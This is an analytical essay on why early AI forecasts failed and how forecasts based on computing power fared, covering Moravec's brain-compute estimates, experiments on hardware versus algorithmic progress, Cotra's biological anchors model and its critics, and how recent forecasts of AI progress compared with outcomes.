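The last step is the most doubtful. Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the paper, objected that the retina is a thin, highly specialised sheet and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would imply 1 million to 10 million MIPS. But his separate estimate, based on the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS.

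Moravec defended size as a better guide than the number of neurons, since one large neuron may do the work of many small ones. He admitted that the retina might do either more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain. He later recalled that his own estimate had risen from the equivalent of 1 million MIPS in the 1970s to 10 million in the 1980s and 100 million in the 1990s.

Moravec thought chess supported the final figure. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and if Deep Blue had been faster or slower, 1/3 or 1/300 might have seemed just as plausible.

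### A prediction from 1976

Moravec proposed his explanation after some of the failures but before others. In May 1976, in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he wrote that computers were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, and called this "a reason for disappointing progress". His explanation was meant to account for the earlier failures, but it also implied that AI would improve once researchers had faster machines.

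AI did improve as computers became faster. Besides the robots that began to drive long distances in the 1990s, Moravec could point to programs that read text. Good programs for reading ordinary print appeared as computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on rules written by people. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came after computers passed 100 MIPS. The hardware and methods changed together, but Moravec thought faster hardware had made the learning methods practical.

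McCarthy replied to the essay that same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He held that existing computers were powerful enough, and he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.

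McCarthy also pointed out that a slow computer should only make a program slow. By Moravec's figures, a computer of the time would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture as thoroughly as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If computing power was all he lacked, he should have been able to show a program that understood a single picture, however slowly.

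This is a strong objection, but nobody gets a vision program right on the first attempt, and a thousand attempts at 44 hours each would take five years. Moravec had argued in his essay that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. Slow computers could therefore have held back AI by making it hard to find out which ideas worked.

The case for blaming hardware is even stronger for tasks that a machine has to do in real time. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that existing computers might seem powerful enough for reasoning, but he called it preposterous to think they were powerful enough for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. A 1 MIPS computer, which runs a million instructions per second, can't carry out even one instruction for each byte, so better programming could not have let it see and hear as people do.

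### Swapping the machines and the methods

Later experiments changed either the hardware or the methods and kept the other fixed, which helps to separate Moravec's explanation from McCarthy's.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a small neural network that read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Training it took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast. He couldn't find the original images, so he used a similar set. He then kept the network about the same size and tried more training data, newer methods, or both.

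| Version of the 1989 network | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt much as in 1989 | 82 |
| With about seven times as much training data | 54 |
| With modern methods | 32 |
| With both | 24 |

Modern methods cut the mistakes by about 60%. They would have run on the 1989 workstation, though training would have taken almost 12 days. LeCun's team therefore lacked some useful methods that its computer could have run. Karpathy thought further improvement would need a larger network and a more powerful computer, but he didn't test this.

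However, faster hardware also helps people find better methods. Running day and night, the 1989 workstation could have tested about 120 versions of the network in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could test that many in three hours.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke limited the computing power of a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, to imitate older machines. It still played at Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, the speed of an ordinary desktop computer in 1994. With better methods, a desktop could therefore have beaten Kasparov three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did.

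Hippke's result also undermines Moravec's evidence from chess. If Moravec had compared Kasparov with Stockfish instead of Deep Blue, he would have had to conclude that Kasparov was using about 1/1,500,000 of his brainpower. The compute a task takes depends heavily on the method, so one machine's success doesn't show how much computing a brain does.

Testing an old program on new hardware is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke describes running Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games to a new version of Stockfish, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. He got a clearer answer by comparing versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, but a good desktop processor had become only about eight times as fast. Hippke attributed 30–50%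 of the progress over those years to compute and the rest to better methods.

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had asked for this experiment, used Hippke's data in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He estimated that modern methods would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, and that modern hardware would have let the team win for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but methods seemed to matter more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old methods hardly improve on faster machines.

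Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested this is because each method works well only within a certain range of computing power. An old method and a new one would perform about equally well on a slow machine, but the new one would keep improving on faster machines after the old one had stopped. Hippke's results fit this, since Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank on the slowest machines he imitated. If Xu is right, there is no single answer to how much of AI's progress came from hardware.

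### What made language models better?

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* rightly objected that chess is far from a typical AI problem. Language models are much closer to human-level AI, and researchers have also tried to estimate how much of these models' progress came from compute and how much from methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Developers also increased the compute they used about ten-million-fold over roughly a decade. If every tenfold gain counts equally, compute provided 7 of about 11.3 tenfold gains, or 62%. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the estimate for methods may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more compute.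 That would raise compute's share to 68%.

These calculations assume that better methods are equally useful at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

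Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by looking at larger scales. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which took more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimated that even an early version of the transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

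The other change that helped more at larger scales was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. They estimate that all the improvements together produced a gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. These two changes accounted for 88% of that, again measured in tenfold gains.

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while modern models have many billions. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that LSTMs might do better if tuned more carefully at each size. But Karpathy's experiment gives their main idea some support. He tried a transformer about as small as the 1989 network, and it did worse than the old design.

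If a method works well only at a large scale, researchers with small computers may test it, see little benefit and drop it. Some breakthroughs in AI may therefore have taken so long partly because nobody had a computer powerful enough to show that the ideas worked, which makes Moravec's explanation harder to separate from McCarthy's.

It also complicates forecasts that treat algorithmic progress as a separate trend. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who keep building larger models of one modern design without improving it. The models seem to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend and also assumes that compute will keep growing may count some of the same progress twice. If compute grows more slowly than she expects, the apparent progress in methods will probably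 slow too.

### The bitter lesson

Readers disagree about how strong a conclusion the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke takes him to mean that growth in compute has mattered by orders of magnitude, and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. Adam Shimi, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, takes the lesson to be that methods that make use of more compute beat methods that rely on hand-coded knowledge.

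Hippke's own experiment contradicts the stronger version, since he found that better chess methods were worth a factor of 100 to 1,000. Shimi's version holds up better because it fits the disappointing results of hand-written knowledge in expert systems and Cyc, and the success of language models that learn from text. It also fits the transformer, whose advantage seems to grow with compute.

But somebody still has to invent the methods that can use the compute. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. They couldn't, because running them on a faster computer would only produce the same canned replies more quickly.

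Carl Shulman had argued in the same discussion that forecasters should pay most attention to compute, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the amount of human work on AI has grown by only a few. Kosoy replied that methods can keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant, because their discoveries accumulate. This makes it hard to judge the importance of methods by the number of people working on them, but Shulman also relied on experiments that directly compare old and new hardware and software.

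The bitter lesson is also easier to apply in hindsight. In his comments on Moravec's paper, Wlodzislaw Duch recalled that Japan's AI project of the 1980s had emphasised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second, and not much came of it. The Japanese researchers relied on computing power, as Sutton would later recommend, but combined it with methods that didn't lead to human-level AI. Someone who accepts the lesson still has to work out which methods will keep improving with more compute, and small experiments can be misleading about this.

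### What a necessary cause says about dates

Computers in the 1970s were probably too weak for human-level AI, whatever else was missing. A machine running at 1 MIPS couldn't process sights and sounds as fast as they arrived, and the methods that work today need vastly more computing power than anyone had then. But faster computers alone would not have been enough. Duch called speed "just one necessary condition", and later experiments support him.

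The excuse is therefore more convincing for some early forecasts than for others. It is convincing for I. J. Good's, since nobody at the time could build the very large neural network he had in mind, and for Simon's chess forecast, since chess programs kept improving as computers got faster. It is much less convincing for Simon and Newell's belief that the computers of 1957 were already powerful enough. Even with a modern computer, they would have needed methods that nobody invented until decades later.

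If computing power is necessary for AI but not sufficient, the date when enough of it becomes available is only the earliest date AI could arrive. Gwern, an independent writer who also commented on Yudkowsky's essay, read Moravec's forecasts this way, reasoning that research can only really start once enough compute is available, so AI would arrive later than the hardware.

The wait after that can be long. If researchers with enough compute have a 5% chance each year of finding the last methods they need, they have an even chance of finding them within about 14 years and a one in ten chance of still looking after almost 45 years. A forecaster can't determine from the hardware trend whether 5% is the right figure.

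Even the earliest date is uncertain. Estimates of the compute required, based on Moravec's and Sandberg's arguments, ranged from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000. Computing power would have to double about 13 times to cover that range, which would take about 13 years if it doubled every year and about 27 if it doubled every two years. Better methods can also reduce the compute required. Chess at Kasparov's level took the equivalent of 3 million MIPS in 1997 and 68 MIPS with the methods of 2020.

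The claim that AI needs ever more compute to advance is more useful to a sceptic than to an optimist. If it is true, AI progress should slow when compute stops growing, and Gundlach and colleagues think that progress in methods might slow as well. But to forecast a slowdown on these grounds, the sceptic has to show that compute will stop growing and that researchers won't find ways to do more with what they have, as chess programmers did.

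## What happened to forecasts that allowed for computing power?

If early AI forecasts failed because their authors overlooked how weak computers were, forecasters who measured that weakness and allowed for it should have done better. Hans Moravec tried this from 1974 onwards, estimating how much computing a brain does and when people could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra built a far more detailed model of the same kind in 2020. Moravec's first dates were decades too early, while many forecasters now think Cotra's central date is about twenty years too late. Both wrote down enough for others to check why.

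### Moravec's successive dates

In 2004, Moravec listed his own forecasts. Each gave a date by which somebody could build or buy a computer as powerful as the brain.

| When he made it | Operations per second needed | What it would take | Expected date | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A few billion dollars and an effort like the Apollo moon programme | About 1984 | |
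| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the kind of effort that goes into weapons laboratories | About 2000 | Nobody had started an Apollo programme for AI |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | Even an AI supercomputer looked unlikely, and he had a new estimate of the brain |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 | He raised the estimate again, but prices were falling faster |

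The first two delays were about money. Lack of funding is a fair excuse if the forecaster made funding a condition beforehand, as the American fusion plan of 1976 did. But Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, asked for much less than an Apollo programme. In the 1978 version of that essay, he reckoned that a $1,000 computer was nearly as powerful as the standard AI machine of the time, and that a million of them would match a brain. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that a million dollars would then be enough, "putting human equivalence within reach".

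The 2004 list omits this forecast, and a lack of billions can't excuse it. The main error was in the price of computers. Moravec's own chart showed prices falling tenfold every five years, so a thousandfold fall would have taken 15 years. He shortened this to ten by assuming that microprocessors would speed up the decline. In 2004 he reported that a university had built a machine that ran at just over 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million, a record low price. That is roughly $600,000 per trillion, so his million-dollar brain equivalent arrived about 15 years late. He was right that computers were too weak, but far too optimistic about how soon they would improve.

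Moravec's later changes were different because he revised his estimate of how much computing a brain does. In the 1980s he replaced a rough count of switching operations with a calculation based on the retina. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. He had a reason for each change that didn't depend on a missed deadline, so neither looks ad hoc. But each raised the estimate about tenfold, so readers should allow for a third such increase.

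Needing ten times as much computing power would not change a forecast much. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) found that the time it took for computing power per dollar to double had fallen from two years to one. The tenfold increase would add a little over three years to the forecast at the faster rate and nearly seven at the slower rate.

Moravec also described the pressure on his colleagues in the 1970s. He wrote that many AI researchers suspected in the early days that their machines were much too small, but later stopped discussing it, partly from wishful thinking and partly because saying so might make AI seem impractical and lose them funding. A shortage of compute and an incentive to overpromise could therefore both have caused the early failures, since the incentive discouraged researchers from mentioning the shortage.

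### Did he predict human-level AI for 2010?

Critics, including the online catalogue AGIRecord, have often treated Moravec's 1988 book as a failed forecast for 2010. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also gave 2010 as Moravec's date for strong AI, in the essay that Shulman, Gwern and others answered in their comments. If Moravec did predict strong AI by 2010, he missed by a wide margin despite allowing for computing power, which would be strong evidence against forecasting AI from hardware.

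Most of the evidence points to a date later than 2010. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano traced the 2010 claim to a sentence about hardware. Moravec thought a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion operations per second. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The $6 million machine of 2004 reached it, so his supercomputer forecast was right.

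In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) gave a later date for the machines themselves. According to a published description, he expected them to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes his opening claim that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. Neither date has passed.

It is unclear whether Moravec's book forecast human-level machines by 2028. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" as such a forecast. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and thought the passage was about computing power on a personal computer. He found a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, but nothing more precise. Christiano read the book as expecting AI to transform the world some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide error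 bars. A fair summary is that Moravec expected a supercomputer to have the necessary hardware by 2010, and human-level machines to arrive between about 2028 and 2038.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec's 1998 argument might have been an updated version of a wrong one, made after he had watched ten more years pass. But according to a description of *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040, only a few years later than he had in his 1988 book. Yudkowsky's suspicion fits the previous decade better, since between 1978 and 1988 Moravec's date for affordable hardware moved from 1988 to about 2030.

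### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec assumed that a computer as powerful as the brain would be enough for human-level AI. But today's AI systems also have to be trained, which takes far more compute than running them for a day. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore tried to estimate the compute needed for training. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, which isn't quite the same as human-level AI.

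Her model has five steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computing a human brain does while growing up, and the highest was the computing done by all animal brains during evolution. Most of the weight went to anchors in between, which imagine training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. These differ in how long a task the network must finish before it finds out how well it did, from seconds to years.
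2. Forecast how fast the price of compute will fall.
3. Forecast how much the best-funded developer will spend on one training run. Cotra expected this to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, because spending can't outgrow the economy for ever.
4. Forecast algorithmic progress, which reduces the amount of compute required.
5. For each future year, work out how likely it is that the compute a developer could afford would be enough.

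The model estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Epoch AI's guide to the model describes it as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Like Moravec's dates, these dates are therefore estimates of when AI becomes possible if compute is the main thing missing.

Kokotajlo reported that Cotra gave even odds that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with 2020 methods. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. In a simplified version of the forecast, effective compute therefore had to grow about a trillionfold, and how long that would take depends on the assumed growth rate.

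| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

An error in the requirement matters much less. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the date would move by less than four years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by about two years at 10.7-fold. Critics spent a lot of time on the anchors, some of which were strange, but even a large mistake there could shift the date less than a wrong growth rate would.

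### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound, and called it "the trick that never works" in the title of his 2021 essay. His main objection was that brains and computers use resources so differently that the date when computers match the brain's resources is a poor guide to when AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody could have forecast AI by working out when engineers would be able to supply a computer with 20 watts. Compute is more relevant than electricity, but Yudkowsky doubted that it was relevant enough to predict a date.

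He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation obsolete. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he reasoned that if existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, people working hard on the problem would probably find better ones before then. He therefore expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, either because existing methods would work sooner or because new ones would replace them. He also pointed out that forecasters tend to put AI about 30 years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years.

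Carl Shulman, who thought compute deserved the most attention, argued that forecasts based on inputs do relatively well by the standards of technology forecasting. He wanted forecasters to use labour and time as inputs too. His argument is a reason to prefer Cotra's method to guessing, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate enough to pick a decade.

Christiano mostly challenged the historical record. If Moravec didn't predict human-level AI for 2010, one of the main examples of the trick failing disappears. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's work, responded in an essay. He used the model mainly to put loose limits on the date rather than to pick one. If a brute-force approach would probably work by mid-century, anyone who expects AI to take several hundred years has to explain why that approach won't work by then.

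Under Karnofsky's reading, Yudkowsky's second argument does not undermine the model, because a better method would only make AI arrive sooner. But that reading makes the model less useful for judging whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Readers who looked only at the headline would also have taken 2052 as a best guess.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. AI has improved mainly through more compute and steady algorithmic progress, as Cotra assumed, and no new approach has made that way of measuring progress obsolete. If current forecasts are correct, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but nobody has yet built the AI that either of them was forecasting.

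### What went wrong with the growth rate?

Alexander blames the late date mostly on Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. She put it at about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI later measured it at about 3-fold. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close.

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study of image recognition, which Davidson also used to convert compute into research effort. It found that the compute needed for a fixed score had halved about every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not yet on transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate abilities. Her final figure implies a halving about every 32 months.

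Two errors produced the gap between 1.3 and 3. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap, and the study she started from accounts for the rest. Without the adjustment, the table would have shown about 4.7-fold growth instead of 3.6-fold, and the date would have been 2038 instead of 2042. Alexander explains the study's share of the gap by arguing that image recognition was a fairly easy task where researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while language models had more room to improve.

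This explanation is unusually good in one respect, because Cotra had pointed to the weak spot herself. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any of the model's other three main components. Blaming one of the four at random would have had only a one in four chance of matching her warning.

Others also noticed the problem before the newer figures came out. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that readers should be wary of its forecast for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for inputs like this one. A range would have put more weight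 on early dates and made the miss less surprising.

But a sceptic could suspect that Cotra would have reached a date near 2050 with any data, because an earlier one would have seemed absurd in 2020. With a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have found reasons to raise the compute requirement. Alexander's account is evidence against this, since she had little other research on algorithmic progress to choose from and was open about her adjustment. But when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change more to further thought and discussion than to new events. The opinions of people around her could have influenced both dates.

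### What Crox's rerun shows

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy starts from Cotra's approach and adds the effect of AI on AI research. He estimated that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. In the model, as AI systems progress from 20% of tasks to all of them, they take over more of the work of improving chips and algorithms, so later systems arrive faster. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson determined the compute required for human-level AI in the same way as Cotra.

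Alexander's figure of 2030 simplifies John Crox's rerun of this model. Crox made two changes, and only one used measured growth rates. His date is for AI that can do every task people were paid to do in 2020, including physical ones.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithmic progress | Late 2034 |
| Lower estimate of the compute required | 2032 |
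| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change rests on Crox's guess that the best AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admits is hard to base on data. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times as much effective compute. Starting from the 2024 systems, Crox arrived at a requirement of about 2 × 10³² operations, 5,000 times lower than the 10³⁶ Davidson had used.

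He then built three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035. The 2030 figure is roughly their average. As of early December 2026, the earliest scenario looks almost certain to be wrong, because it required AI to be able to automate every task by the end of the year.

Correcting only the growth rates gives late 2034, which is the closest thing here to a rerun with actual inputs. Cotra and Davidson's underestimate of growth therefore explains about half of the shift to late 2028. The other half comes from replacing the old compute requirement with one that starts from the AI systems of 2024 and counts up. The new figure still relies partly on biology, since Davidson's estimate of the gap between 1% and 100% automation drew in part on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. Someone who says that the old model was right except for one input can cite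 2034, but not 2028 or 2030.

Some of the growth figures also need correcting. Alexander gives 3.6-fold both as the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and as the growth in physical compute that developers achieved. Crox puts the expected growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold and the measured growth at about 12-fold. On Crox's figures, the error was even larger than Alexander reports, yet fixing it moved the date by only about five years, partly because the model still required 10³⁶ operations.

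Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth in research effort, with each doubling of effort producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so Crox couldn't enter the corrected growth rate directly. To get the measured 3-fold progress a year, Crox assumed that effort grows 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. This makes the model agree with recent progress, but it doesn't test Davidson's view of how effort leads to progress.

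The explanation would still hold if Epoch AI's estimate of the gains from better methods were about ten times too high over 11 years, as Whitfill suggested. Yearly progress would then be about 2.4-fold instead of 3-fold, which delays the date by only about a year in the simplified calculation. Cotra's figure would still have been much too low.

### How far can anyone check the explanation?

In the climate reruns, Hausfather and colleagues could compare the corrected projections with measured temperatures, but Crox could compare his result only with other forecasts. Many people who now expect AI by about 2030 have seen the same figures on compute and algorithmic progress that he used. If they all reasoned from those figures, their agreement with Crox adds little evidence that the date is right.

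The model's compute requirement is also harder to test than Alexander suggests. He points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible middle anchor would hardly change the predicted date. But the evidence so far concerns only the low anchors. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy noted that Cotra's lowest anchor, based on a human lifetime, was only about ten times the compute of the largest models in use. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, developers passed that anchor within about two years, and no transformative AI appeared.

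Alexander also rules out the anchor that assumes AI needs to learn only from tasks lasting seconds, because systems that can do such tasks have existed for a while. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Nobody can yet rule out the highest anchors this way. A forecaster who updates on this evidence should drop the low anchors and keep the high ones, which makes the date slightly later. Alexander drops both to show how little they matter, but this gives no weight to the low anchors' failure.

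Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's essay, raised another problem with this estimate, which Alexander passes on in *Open Thread 422*. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence of how efficient algorithms were in 2020 in particular.

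If Cotra's estimate really describes the algorithms of 2000 or 2040, her compute requirement for 2020 is off by twenty years of algorithmic progress. That would be an error of about 190-fold at her rate of progress, or about 3.5 billion-fold if efficiency improves 3-fold a year. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, the smaller error would move the forecast date by about two years and the larger by about nine. Alexander explains the miss by faster algorithmic progress, which also makes this weakness in the model more serious. He found the point interesting enough to ask whether everyone had missed it.

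Changes the model left out could also have brought the date forward. From about 2024, developers improved their systems by letting them use more computing power while answering, which was not one of Cotra's four inputs. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain much of the error. But he measures it against a trillionfold gap in training compute, and such a change might let a system do harder work without closing that gap. If so, AI seems to be ahead of Cotra's schedule partly because the model omitted this change, and correcting the growth rate would not fix that.

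If human-level AI arrives in about 2028, the date Moravec predicted in 1988 will also have been roughly right. But he expected human-level AI once a cheap personal computer could match the brain, and today's developers train their systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. A correct date would therefore be weak evidence for his method, just as Mitchell's accurate temperatures were weak evidence for a climate model in which two errors cancelled out.

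## Do today's AI forecasts rest on tested explanations?

The famous early forecasts of AI were too optimistic, but most forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 have proved too cautious. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The question was about problems like the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each.

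In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

A median of 2054 allows for an earlier date, so one early solution doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Correcting for that optimism is common, but here it would have moved the date beyond 2054 and made the forecast worse.

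In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) the looser question of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040.

They also disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30% or less. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the optimists about 2.7 times as much on this subject (81/30). For 2030, the figures were 50% and 10%, which would make the ratio five.

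The panel was also too cautious in other forecasts. Most members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Todd says it did so in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

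### Was everyone too slow?

Todd says almost everyone underestimated AI, but the results were more mixed when Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
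| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because many people answered after seeing a big jump. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024. That was already above the median forecast from earlier respondents for the end of 2025.

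The revenue forecast was the worst miss, and Epoch AI tested two possible explanations. The first was that forecasters had mistaken annualised revenue for the year's total, but of the 33 who gave reasons, only two had clearly done so and nine clearly hadn't. The second was that the survey had misled them by giving an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would give only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains less than a quarter of the $14.4 billion miss. Forecasters mainly failed to expect almost fivefold growth.

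Short-term accuracy like this is weak evidence of who is right about human-level AI. The half of respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected a later date. One reason is that people who agree about test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades partly because he thinks the tests are a poor guide to it. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents, although her 2020 model now looks about twenty years too slow.

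### Todd's two mistakes

In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace. After joining the LEAP panel that August, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

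Todd gives two main reasons for his forecasting errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also added where he should have multiplied. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 8% six months later, not 6%. Two years after the 2% score, doubling every six months gives 32%, while adding two percentage points every six months gives 10%.

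Both explanations place the fault in his own method, and anyone can compare them with his forecasts. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He has done much more than offer a plausible story, because he named a cause, changed his method and forecast again.

This is still a small test, covering one person's forecasts over about ten months, which he scored himself. Both corrections also raise forecasts, and anyone who raised their forecasts would probably have done better in a year of fast progress, whatever their explanation for earlier failures. A slowdown would be a better test because it would distinguish a forecaster who has learned to read trends from one who has only become more optimistic.

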